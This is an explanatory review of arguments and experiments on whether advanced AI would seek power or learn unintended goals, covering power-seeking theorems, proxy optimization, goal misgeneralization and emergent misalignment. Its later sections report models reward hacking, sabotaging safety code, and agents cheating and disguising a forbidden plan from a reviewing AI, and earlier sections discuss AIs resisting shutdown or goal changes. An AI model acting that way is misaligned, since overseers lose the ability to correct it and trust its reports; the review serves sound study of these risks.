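Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the reward an optimal agent could get from there, averaged over many possible goals. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2 and a free choice of three end states has a power of 3/4. This definition doesn't guarantee that seeking power is optimal. In one of their examples, an agent has two actions. The first lets it choose from three end states, and the second leads more directly to two of the same three. The first action gives more power (3/4 against 2/3), but the second is optimal for two thirds of random goals,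 because the agent's favourite end state is usually one of those two and the second action reaches it more directly.

The result also depends on how we divide up the end states. If the model had seven ways for the agent to choose shutdown and only three ways for it to stay on, random rewards would favour shutdown with probability 7/10. It seems right that an agent has more control over the future when it is on, and that a realistic model would therefore have more end states in which it stays on, but this is an assumption about the world and not part of the theorem.

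The biggest limitation is that developers don't choose rewards at random. They usually try to specify a good one. The theorem counts every rearrangement equally, which is the principle of indifference again, and Turner and colleagues say in a footnote that some rearrangements may be much more likely than others in practice. Developers who want an agent that accepts shutdown can choose one of the 6 assignments that favour it, and the existence of the other 18 doesn't make this harder. The theorem is about μ(A), the share of possible goals that are acceptable, and not about p(A), the probability that training produces an acceptable one. Turner and colleagues reply only that it may be difficult to specify a reward that doesn't encourage bad kinds of power-seeking.

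They also admit they don't yet formally understand when a power-seeking agent would take power from others. An agent can gain options without anyone losing any, so it takes another argument to get from "most random goals favour staying on" to "most random goals are bad for people".

### Agents that aren't optimal

No real AI is perfectly optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition called retargetability. A decision-making procedure is retargetable if changing its settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. In the video game Pac-Man, suppose the player can die to a ghost, eat a cherry or eat an apple. Each set of preferences that puts death first can be turned into two that put fruit first, by swapping death with the cherry or with the apple. In general, if every setting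 that leads to the smaller set of outcomes has n rearrangements of its own that lead to the larger set, then at least n times as many settings lead to the larger set.

This result covers many kinds of agent, including a simple one that tries out actions and learns which gives the most reward, and one that picks an outcome at random. The random agent survives two times out of three in the Pac-Man example, although it has no goals.

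The theorem's prediction depends on whether the settings assign rewards to final outcomes or to actions. Turner and Tadepalli use the game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player starts with five possible actions, and consider what would happen if every action except going down led to death. If rewards are assigned at random to final outcomes, going down is usually the best choice, because a living player can reach far more outcomes. If they are assigned at random to the actions themselves, going down has the highest reward only one time in five, so the player usually dies.

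Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will be more retargetable over outcomes, meaning that changing the reward can more readily change the outcome. DQN, an older algorithm, never gets out of the first room of the video game Montezuma's Revenge, whatever the reward. A method that explores well can learn to leave or to stay, depending on which earns more reward. Turner and Tadepalli expect advanced training to produce agents that seek power under most settings of the reward.

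But retargetability helps developers too. If changing the reward reliably changes what the agent pursues, developers have a good way to aim it at something acceptable, and the case for danger depends on them aiming badly. If the reward doesn't reliably determine what the agent pursues, we can infer little about most trained agents from a theorem about most rewards. Turner and Tadepalli warn that reward changes a network during training but doesn't ensure that the network will pursue reward. They also say their results give no cause for concern in some cases, including when an AI is aligned or isn't retargetable.

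### Weaker results from philosophers

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow finds much less convergence. Gallow imagines a superintelligence called Sia whose desires can concern any detail of how the world goes, including which action she took. Three assumptions make her desires random: we expect her to like every possible world equally, she is equally likely to like a world more or less than we expect, and knowing how much she likes one world doesn't help us predict how much she likes another.

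In any one-off decision, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either of two given acts. If the acts are "resist shutdown" and "accept shutdown", she resists with probability 1/2. When there are n acts, she has at least a 1/2^(n−1) chance of choosing any given one, so at least 12.5% when there are four.

This is consistent with the 3/4 in the earlier example. Gallow also proves that when decisions come in sequence, Sia is biased towards acts that give her more choices later. Staying on gives her more choices when three of the four end states require her to be on. Gallow stresses that having more choices isn't the same as having survival, resources or power, though they sometimes go together.

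Sia has two further biases. One is towards keeping her present desires, as Bostrom predicted, although *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. The other is towards acts that leave less to chance. Suppose act A leads to one world for certain, while B and C each lead, with equal probability, to one of four worlds, all different. If Sia's liking for each world is drawn independently from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the values of B and C are each an average of four such numbers and have a standard deviation of only 1/2. A's value varies more, so A is the best of the three about 40% of the time, compared with about 30% each for B and C. It is also more often the worst. Gallow points out that a new and disruptive agent might leave more to chance by surviving than by shutting down,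 so this bias could even favour shutdown.

Gallow concludes that the three biases "at best weakly support" the claim that superintelligence is likely to be catastrophic. But Sia is a strange agent, because how much she likes one world is unrelated to how much she likes any other. She might love a world with a million paperclips and hate the same world with one more. The agents people worry about have patterned desires, such as wanting more of something, which could give them a much stronger reason to collect resources. Gallow's result shows that rationality alone doesn't supply that stronger reason, but it leaves open whether AIs with realistic bad goals would have one.

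Gallow also argues that power could be useful to an AI that had no good reason to pursue it, a distinction people often miss. Similarly, being a billionaire would help most people get what they want, but few try to become one, because trying takes time and will probably fail. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes the related objection that agents have several goals and won't always sacrifice the rest for one. To predict catastrophe, one has to show that the AI would accept the complete disempowerment of humanity in order to gain power. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* adds that the argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal.

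One reply is that grabbing power would have only minor downsides for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a downside is just something the agent doesn't want, so anyone who calls the downsides minor is already assuming something about its desires. Gallow is right, so the reply works only for particular kinds of goal. It fails, for example, for an AI that wants to fetch some milk quickly, because taking over the world first would delay it.

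Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to identify what is right about the original idea. The earlier theorems assume particular kinds of reward or environment, while Tarsney allows any finite tree of decisions and chance events, and any goals that assign values to the final outcomes. Tarsney assumes that goals are chosen at random in a way that treats all outcomes alike and rules out no assignment of values in advance. Tarsney finds that power is a convergent instrumental goal in this setting, but that no notion of power can rank every pair of options.

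An example shows why there might be no ranking. Suppose there are ten outcomes. The safe option gives the agent a free choice among three of them. The gamble gives it a 50% chance of a free choice among all ten and a 50% chance of being left with a fourth outcome. If the agent values only one outcome, it prefers the gamble for seven of the ten outcomes it might value. If it values five of the ten equally and the rest not at all, it prefers the safe option 48% of the time and the gamble 8% of the time. Someone who knows nothing about the agent's goals therefore can't say which option it would choose.

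The problem disappears if one option guarantees the agent a free choice among all ten outcomes, because that option is at least as good as any other, whatever the agent's goal. Tarsney therefore thinks instrumental convergence is more useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. A superintelligence might be such an agent, but current AI systems are not. Tarsney is unsure how much weight to give the wider argument for catastrophe, partly because it is unclear whether training an AI not to seek power will be hard.

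### Leaving out something people value

Developers aim for a good goal, so a nearly right one may be a more realistic worry than a random one. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study a robot whose goal is an incomplete proxy for what people want. In their model, people care about L features of the world and always prefer more of each, but the robot's goal depends on only J of them, where J < L. Resources are limited, so past some point the robot can raise one feature only by lowering another.

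Their example is a system that recommends content. People care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the true value is the sum of the four. Revenue and engagement are the easiest to measure, so the designers put only those into the proxy. Limited attention and space mean that the squares of the four features can't add up to more than 100. If no feature can fall below zero, the system might go through these stages:

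| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy score | True value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the proxy and the true value rise together, so anyone watching would conclude that the system works. But the proxy keeps rising after the true value has started to fall, and people end up worse off than when they started.

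Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot settles down anywhere, every feature it was not told about will be at its minimum. This needn't be a disaster, since the minimum might be quite tolerable. Their main theorem gives the conditions under which things get as bad as you like. It assumes that the robot pushes its proxy as high as it can go, and then requires two things:

- If you change the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, the set of achievable states that are at least as good as any given level has to be compact.)
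- At least one of the omitted features can fall low enough.

The proof starts with the achievable states that people would rate at u or better, and picks the one with the highest proxy score. From there, the robot can always lower an omitted feature slightly and spend the freed resources on something in the proxy. That gives a higher proxy score, so a robot that keeps improving its score must eventually leave the states people would rate at u or better, whatever optimization method it uses.

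A small example shows what the two conditions do. Let x be a factory's output and y the safety of the people near it, with x + y at most 10. Suppose the true value is −2^(−x) − 2^(−y), so each extra unit of either matters half as much as the one before. The best the factory can do is 5 of each, which is worth about −0.06. A robot that cares only about output pushes safety to its minimum:

| Lowest possible safety | Output | True value |
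| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | −1 |
| −5 | 15 | −32 |
| −10 | 20 | −1,024 |

If people instead valued x + y, a unit of output would always make up for a unit of lost safety. The true value would be 10 in every row, and leaving out safety would do no harm. The theorem's first condition would fail, because the factory could keep trading safety for output forever without lowering the true value. People's actual values mostly seem to be of the first kind, where more of one good thing eventually stops making up for the loss of another. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that diminishing returns of this sort, with some technical assumptions, are enough to meet the first condition.

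### What can prevent the harm

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that several changes to the robot prevent this outcome. If the robot keeps every omitted feature unchanged, any gain in the proxy is also a gain in true value. But the robot then has to avoid affecting many things that nobody has written down, which they call a difficult problem.

People could also supervise the robot, giving it a new proxy at regular intervals or switching it off. This achieves nothing against the worst possible robot, which might destroy an enormous amount of some omitted feature for a tiny gain in the proxy before anyone could react. The best policy in that case is to switch it off at once. Supervision works better if the robot lowers an omitted feature only when this frees resources for the proxy. People should then choose as the proxy the features that currently give them the most value per unit of resources.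 In the recommendation example, these are revenue and engagement at first, and people should stop the robot when all four features reach 5. This method guarantees improvement as long as the robot changes the world slowly compared with how fast people can respond.

Combining the two approaches brings the system to the best achievable state, but it requires the assumptions of both. The robot must also let people change its proxy, and an agent still pursuing the old proxy has a reason to resist that.

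### Choosing the best of a million options

How much a flawed goal matters also depends on optimization power. In bits, picking the best of about a million options counts as 20. Suppose an AI makes the choice using a proxy:

proxy = true value + error.

Suppose an AI chooses the option with the highest proxy score, which is the option's true value plus an error. If the true values and errors are independent and both normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the highest-scoring of a million options will on average have a proxy score of about 6.9, half of it from true value (about 3.4) and half from error. Choosing by true value directly would give about 4.9. The AI loses some of the benefit, but it still gets an excellent option, and choosing from more options gives a better one on average.

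The answer is very different if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are far more common than under a normal distribution. Suppose the chance that an error exceeds x is 1/x², for any x of at least 1. Nine errors in ten are below 3.2, so on a small sample this proxy might look only slightly worse than the first one. The table gives the average true value of the winner in each case:

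| Bits | Number of options | Normal errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2.3 | 0.08 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 3.4 | 0.003 |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 5.0 | Practically 0 |

The two columns differ because a true value above 7 turns up about once in 780 billion options, while a heavy-tailed error above 7 turns up once in 49. An AI searching for a very high score therefore finds an option with an ordinary true value and a huge error. The first few bits of search raise the winner's true value slightly, but searching harder then lowers it.

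Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove results of this kind for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train language models. Developers first train a reward model to predict which answers people will prefer, then train the language model to score well on it. They usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original language model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, to limit the damage from errors in the reward model. Picking the best of 2^20 answers amounts to a divergence of about 18.6 bits, so the penalty acts roughly as a limit on optimization power. If the errors have light tails, loosening the penalty lets the best policies achieve arbitrarily high true value. If the errors have heavy tails, some policies get arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original model.

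Kwa and colleagues then measured some reward models and found errors consistent with light tails, which is reassuring about those models. They caution that heavy-tailed distributions are common in the real world and that future sources of reward may have heavy-tailed errors.

Neither case in the table is a catastrophe in the ordinary sense. With heavy-tailed errors, the AI ends up with an average option, so the search is wasted but nobody is worse off than with a random pick. Selection does harm when the options with the largest errors also tend to be bad. There is reason to expect this when the proxy omits features people value, because the robot gets its extra proxy score by taking resources away from those features.

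### How close is close enough

Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, argues that small differences between an AI's values and ours needn't be catastrophic. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022), she points out that people's values differ, and that even one person might reach different conclusions depending on how their reflection went. Human values therefore span a range, and an AI whose values fell within that range would be no worse for you, on average, than a future that other people controlled. She says that showing nobody can align an AI perfectly is not enough to show that the result would be catastrophic, because people only need to get close enough, and nobody knows how close that is.

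Grace also objects to the claim that value is fragile. The usual examples remove one component of human values entirely. She compares this to calling human faces fragile because a face looks wrong without a nose. A child drawing a face from memory might forget the nose, but an AI trained on many photographs almost never does. An AI that learns human values from data might likewise get every component slightly wrong without leaving any out.

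The omitted-features theorem is about leaving out the nose. It requires the proxy to ignore at least one feature completely, so it doesn't apply to an AI that gives every feature some weight. In the recommendation example, suppose the system gives diversity and well-being a weight of w, while revenue and engagement keep a weight of 1:

| Weight w | True value at the proxy's best point | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
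| 1 | 20 | None |
| 0.8 | 19.9 | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 19.0 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 15.5 | 23% |
| 0 | 14.1 | 29% |

An AI that undervalued half of what people care about by 20% would lose less than 1% of the achievable value, even if it optimized as hard as possible. This result supports Grace's view.

The factory example shows when a small error in an AI's goal can still be disastrous. An AI might learn that each extra unit of safety matters half as much as the one before, but give safety a weight of 0.9 instead of 1. It would choose about 5.1 units of output and 4.9 of safety, which is nearly perfect. Another AI might learn the rule x + 0.9y, which gives safety the same weight but makes swapping a unit of safety for a unit of output always a gain of 0.1. It will push safety to the minimum, and if the minimum is −10, the true value will be −1,024, the same as if the designers had left safety out.

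The two AIs could look similar while the factory ran near normal conditions, and both would count as having values close to ours. They differ in what they want far from those conditions, where developers have little data. Whether a small difference in values is catastrophic depends on whether the AI's goal has the right diminishing returns, how low the neglected features can go, and how far the AI pursues its goal. For a proxy with scattered errors, it also depends on how heavy-tailed the errors are.

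Grace's comparison with faces doesn't test any of this, because a website that displays random samples from an image model applies almost no selection. A closer comparison would be searching a trillion images for the one that a face detector scores highest. That image could easily get its high score from the detector's mistakes and look nothing like a face.

Grace's better answer is to doubt that useful AIs have to raise their proxy as far as possible, as the omitted-features theorem assumes the robot does. Someone who runs a shop to make a profit doesn't try to turn the galaxy into shops. If extreme optimization tends to produce bad results, customers have a reason to prefer systems that pursue their goals in a more limited way, at least when the customers themselves suffer from the results. But a system that only ever pursued its goals in this limited way might not count as a superintelligence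 under the optimization definition.

Grace makes an exception for schemers. If training accidentally produced one, its real goal "could be just about anything", so the theorems about nearly right goals would no longer apply.

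## What training finds: evolution and controlled experiments

The evidence about p(A), the probability that training produces an acceptable goal, comes from human evolution, animal breeding, and experiments on small networks and current language models. We rely on these cases because theorems about random or imperfect goals can't establish which goals training produces, and nobody can build a large sample of superintelligences and count the acceptable ones.

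### Evolution and contraception

Natural selection favoured humans who reproduced, but their descendants invented contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares treat this as the main precedent for AI training. They imagine a company that trains an AI to paint a barn red, in *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was...* on their book's website. The AI might come to like smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks, any of which would get the barn painted. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to end up with a jumble of such drives that would make it behave quite differently if it became much smarter.

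In the same way, wanting sex and food was enough to make early humans reproduce. Sperm and egg banks later made it possible to have hundreds of children, but few people were interested. Yudkowsky and Soares ran an informal online poll asking whether people would pay one dollar for a "superbeing" to give one of their 46 chromosomes to each of a million babies, which in genetic terms is like having about 21,700 children. About 49% of more than 1,500 respondents said no, and about 70% said no at a price of $10,000. They advise against taking these numbers too seriously, partly because Yudkowsky's Twitter followers aren't a representative sample.

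Many people want children, but in *A lot of people want kids*, on the same website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people want families rather than copies of their genes. They imagine a treatment that protects children from all illness by replacing the DNA in their cells with different molecular machinery. They think nearly all parents would eventually accept it.

*The Evolution Argument Sucks*, an essay on LessWrong, objects that natural selection favours inherited traits, not particular molecules. An animal gains nothing by filling its cells with spare copies of its DNA. If the treated children still took after their parents and passed those traits on, the treatment would succeed by the standard of natural selection. That seems right, so the DNA example doesn't work, but the examples of contraception and sperm banks still do. A commenter on the essay aptly notes that humans have far more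 babies than chance would produce and far fewer than they could, and that whether to call this "aligned" is a matter of interpretation.

An AI that cared about people as much as people care about reproduction would therefore care about them somewhat. Yudkowsky and Soares don't find this comforting, because they expect such an AI to invent a way to satisfy the drives behind its friendliness without doing people any good, much as contraception lets people satisfy their sex drive without reproducing.

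### Genomes, brains and dogs

The most common objection to comparing AI training with evolution is that evolution never shaped anyone's goals directly. It could only select genomes, and each brain then did its own learning. A human genome has about 3 billion letters, which fit in 750 megabytes, while an adult brain has about 100 trillion connections. Developers instead use gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts every parameter of a network to reduce its error. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, compare evolution to training a program that then trains a network. They aren't surprised that the resulting network has unpredictable quirks, and they think this tells us little about training a network directly.

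*The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that no genome could reliably produce adults who want something as abstract as genetic fitness, whatever environment they grow up in. If evolution's task was impossible, its failure is very weak evidence that AI developers will fail at an easier one.

Barnett and his co-authors, who founded the AI company Mechanize, prefer to compare training with human learning. Someone who grows up in a culture where everybody thinks lending money at interest is immoral will very probably think so too. But this comparison isn't entirely reassuring, because according to *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, the brain has built-in rewards that parents can't change, and it can reward people for cruelty and cheating. AI developers, by contrast, choose what to reward, as dog breeders do.

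Dogs have turned out fairly well. They have lower levels of stress hormones than wolves and release oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding, when they see human faces. Many breeds rarely attack people unprovoked. Training should be more precise than breeding, because a breeder has to wait for a useful mutation. A language model can also represent the idea of what its developers want, which a dog genome can't. But understanding that idea doesn't guarantee that the model will act on it.

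But breeders selected dogs for behaving well at the level of intelligence dogs have. The essay describes hypothetical superintelligent dogs that replace humans with ideal owners, who would love them and play with them more than any human could. A breeder who checked only whether dogs were friendly would never find out that they wanted this. The essay suggests that breeders could keep correcting the dogs' goals if they raised the dogs' intelligence gradually.

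That depends on intelligence rising gradually. Some researchers expect a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly leap ahead and its good behaviour fails to keep up, as happened when humans went from stone tools to spacecraft in a very short time by evolutionary standards. Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, attributes that leap to a peculiarity of evolution, which is that almost everything an animal learned died with it until humans found a way to pass on what they knew. Developers already put most of their computing power into one big model that keeps what it learns, so they have no similar waste left to eliminate.

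Defenders of the analogy can fall back on a weaker claim. One participant in *Natural selection vs gradient descent* argues that a system trained with a certain reward won't necessarily want to maximize that reward, or even know what it is, and that evolution is a good example. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* accepts this much. But the weaker claim establishes only that training can fail to produce the intended goal, and the conclusion that a superintelligence would probably be unacceptable also depends on how often that happens.

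### Whether the theory can be tested

Barnett and his co-authors also complain that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory is compatible with anything an AI might do. On their theory, if a model is friendly, that is because its developers trained it to seem friendly, and if it misbehaves, that is because of its alien drives. Barnett and his co-authors compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office wants to poison everyone. That is one possible motive, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence.

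We trust the coworker partly because we have met thousands of other people who shared food, and hardly any were poisoners. Nobody has comparable experience with superintelligent AIs. A commenter on the essay adds that some failures may not appear until a system is capable enough to plan them, so insisting on seeing them first means waiting for them to happen. Still, if friendly conduct isn't evidence against alien drives, unfriendly conduct is at best weak evidence for them, because the theory would have survived either result.

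Researchers can test the general claim, even if they can't test how it applies to superintelligence. It implies that when two goals lead to the same behaviour throughout training, a network will sometimes learn the wrong one. Researchers can set up such a case and check which goal the network learns.

Barnett and his co-authors expect developers to find and fix problems as AI improves, much as they made language models more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5. They point out that there are many stages between a powerless AI and one that could take over the world. Microsoft, for instance, would be hard to shut down but couldn't conquer anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares are less hopeful because developers don't understand what they are fixing. *Why does gradient descent matter?*, also on their website, describes a trained AI as a mostly working answer that a simple optimizer happened to find, not something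 an engineer designed.

### Networks that could memorize but don't

A network's inductive bias is its tendency to find some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. It helps to know what kind of solution training finds in general before looking at goals.

Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They replaced the correct labels in CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten categories, with random ones. The networks learned the random labels perfectly, without any change to the training settings. On new photographs their error approached 90%, the same as guessing. Networks of the same design do well on new photographs when trained on the correct labels.

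This rules out a simple explanation of why networks work. Statisticians used to say that a method generalizes well if it can represent only simple rules, because then it has no room to memorize. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that a network restricted to simple rules should have failed to learn the random labels, but the networks in the experiment learned them. So they can memorize the real labels too, yet for some reason they usually find a rule that works on new photographs.

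Perhaps the rules that work simply take up more room. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard and colleagues compared trained networks with random ones. (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, which uses a few examples at a time.) Let S be the training data and P(f) the probability that a network with random parameters computes the function f. Among the random networks that happen to fit S, the share that compute f is

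P(f | S) = P(f) / Σ P(g), summing over every g that fits S.

*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) describes training between 10,000 and 1,000,000 networks from different random starting points until each got every training example right, then counting how often training produced each function. If training selects only for fitting the data, these frequencies should be close to P(f | S). *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) cites the results as evidence that SGD approximately samples from P(f | S).

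Scherlis and Belrose also describe an experiment by Chiang and colleagues that doesn't use gradient descent. Their "Guess & Check" method draws random parameters until it finds a network that fits the training data. These networks did about as well on new examples as networks trained normally, at least on very simple tasks.

Both experiments fit Turner's point that some behaviours result from many more parameter settings than others. Good solutions can therefore be common among the parameter settings that fit the data, even when they are a tiny minority of the functions.

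Guess & Check would never produce a language model. Scherlis and Belrose estimated the chance of getting Pythia 31M, a very small language model, by setting its parameters at random. They counted a network as a match if its predictions were almost indistinguishable from Pythia's. To estimate the volume of parameter space that matching networks occupy, they started from the trained network and moved in a random direction until its predictions changed noticeably, then repeated this in many other directions. In a space with millions of dimensions, most of the volume lies along a few directions where this distance is unusually long, and random sampling nearly always misses them. The simple version of the method is therefore likely to be wrong by millions of orders of magnitude, so they sampled more heavily in directions where they expected parameter changes to affect predictions less.

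They put the probability at about 1 in 10^360,000,000, or 1.2 billion bits. We can't infer from that figure whether good networks are rarer than bad ones, because a language model that wrote fluently and had terrible goals would also be extremely rare. The relevant figure is the ratio of good to bad networks among those that fit the training data equally well.

For that comparison, Scherlis and Belrose trained one image network normally and another with an added incentive to misclassify a separate set of images. Both did well on the normal training images, but the second did worse on new ones. As predicted, the region of similar networks around the second had a smaller volume. They caution that they don't know how accurate their volume estimates are, and they doubt that the probability of training reaching a region is exactly proportional to its volume.

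These results count against the strict counting argument, as we would expect from Belrose and Pope's critique. But "good" here means giving the right answer on new examples of the same kind. A bias towards simple functions helps find the right answer when that answer is simple. If a wrong goal also fits the training data and is just as simple, the bias doesn't help and may even favour the wrong goal.

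### The coin at the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin, the only source of reward, was always at the far right. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the monsters and reached the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin.

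This is goal misgeneralization, in which a trained system stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one. It is more worrying than ordinary failure because an incompetent agent would have fallen into a pit instead of skillfully pursuing the wrong goal. The result also confirms the weaker claim about evolution, since the reward was exactly what the researchers wanted, yet the agent learned to pursue something else that had always accompanied it in training.

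An agent that runs right will sometimes hit the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, and that one playing without regard to the coin got it in 55.50%. If the standard agent had gone after the coin in a fraction f of levels, and always got it when it did, then

f + (1 − f) × 0.555 = 0.5913,

which makes f about 8%. Even that may be too generous, since the extra coins could come from getting stuck less often.

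Langosco and colleagues found that very little variety made a big difference. When just 2% of the training levels had the coin in a random place, the agent became far more likely to go for it. Ignoring the coin would have cost hardly anything in those levels. The coin is worth 10 points, so if an agent hits it by accident about 55% of the time, it loses

0.02 × 0.45 × 10 = 0.09 points per level,

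or less than 1% of the available reward. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that the coins didn't even have to be spread over the whole level. An agent that trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth learned to find them everywhere else too.

Training found the rule "get the coin" as soon as "go right" stopped working perfectly. The many-ways-to-succeed argument would have led us to expect a different result, because astronomically many strange rules other than "get the coin" fit both the ordinary levels and a few unusual ones.

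Other experiments by Langosco and colleagues were less encouraging, and showed that a few varied examples aren't always enough to teach an agent the intended goal. They trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, and it kept going to the corner after they moved the cheese. Varying the cheese's position within a small region around the corner during training helped, but the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

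In another maze the agent learned to reach a yellow line, then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Neither choice is really a mistake, because training gave no evidence of whether colour or shape mattered. The preference for colour came from the network's inductive bias.

An experiment with keys and chests shows how an instrumental goal can become a final one, as money sometimes does for people. The agent got a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it always made sense to collect another key. When the researchers provided twice as many keys as chests instead, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it had no use for half of them.

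These agents may not have a single goal. The CoinRun agent has an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts future reward. The critic gave the highest value to standing next to the wall at the end of the level. When the researchers made that wall permeable, the actor ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, so inferring the agent's goal from the critic would have given the wrong answer.

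The 2% result is reassuring if developers know which goals they need to tell apart, which is easy with a coin and a wall. But suppose they want an honest assistant and reward it whenever a human grader likes the answer. When the grader is wrong, the reward favours pleasing the grader over being honest. If 2% of examples are enough to teach an agent to find coins, having the grader be wrong in 2% of examples could be enough to teach an assistant to flatter.

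*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* makes a broader version of this argument. Real training data is full of errors that developers don't know about, so the AI with the highest score rarely has the values they intended. An AI that actually cared about doing good might waste time considering whether solving yet another calculus problem was the best use of its effort, and score slightly worse than one that didn't.

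### Goals and values in language models

Language models learn from human writing before anyone rewards them, so their goals may be more human than those of a game-playing agent. They may also be easier to change by accident. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues gave GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without warning the user. On eight questions the researchers selected, all unrelated to programming, the retrained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as that AIs should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the same questions.

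Training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a computer security class. The model seems to have learned something about what kind of assistant would secretly hand over dangerous code, and to have become a bit more like that assistant in general.

This result bears on the earlier calculation, which treated a goal as a list of independent choices. If a model's values were independent, teaching it to be careless about security would not change its views on slavery. In practice many of its values moved together, so there may be far fewer combinations for training to choose between. Getting one value right could then help get many others right, and mistakes could spread in the same way. The result also fits a complaint by Barnett and his co-authors that the bad behaviour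 Yudkowsky and Soares cite looks human, not alien. The model's views on slavery resemble those of villains who are familiar from human writing.

Betley and colleagues chose bad training data on purpose. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), researchers at Anthropic studied a more natural cause, reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training where those tricks worked. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time it began to show other kinds of misbehaviour in tests, which nobody had trained it to do. When the researchers asked it to work on code for a safety project, it tried to sabotage the project in 12% of cases.

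Ordinary safety training on conversations made the model behave well in conversations but not when it worked as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting helped more. It still cheated, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. The same cheating was rewarded with or without this statement, but the model generalized from it very differently. A developer who knew only the reward couldn't have predicted which goals the model would learn.

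Mazeika and colleagues tried to measure models' values in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving some money or saving a life, and looked for a utility function that predicted the choices. If a model prefers A to B and B to C but C to A, no utility function fits its choices. They found that more capable models chose more consistently, which weakens the objection that language models are too erratic to have preferences.

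No developer would have chosen some of these preferences. For example, GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. But the questions forced a choice, so even if a model weighted all lives equally, small biases in how it broke ties could look like a difference in value. A model's answers about imaginary trades may also be a poor guide to how it would act. The study is better evidence that training can leave a model with unintended preferences than that the models tested have these particular ones.

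Developers can change a model's behaviour with further training. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner assigned AI agents to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery, power seeking and reward hacking. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Five of them worked on each problem for up to 48 hours, reading the literature, proposing training methods and testing them on small open models. Each attempt used about half an hour of training on one processor.

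For each test, the score was the share of the remaining gap that a method closed:

closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score).

The agents tried to maximize the geometric mean of this share across three to five tests, so a method had to improve the result on every test to score above zero. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

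The best methods reduced all ten kinds of bad behaviour. They also worked on a test the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the retrained models did better than the originals in almost every comparison. Methods that the agents developed against a single test didn't generalize, so variety mattered here as it did in CoinRun.

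In the runs for which Chen and colleagues report figures on flattery, the complete system closed only 23% to 29% of the gap. The agents took about six hours on average to beat the best ideas from 28 experienced human researchers, but the comparison wasn't fair. The humans had up to eight hours to propose one idea and couldn't revise it, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts.

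Chen and colleagues also caught the agents, whose job was to make other AIs honest, cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance, but some built training data that imitated the tests, and eight tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the AI that reviewed their proposals. None of the methods reported in the paper came from these attempts.

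### From these experiments to a superintelligence

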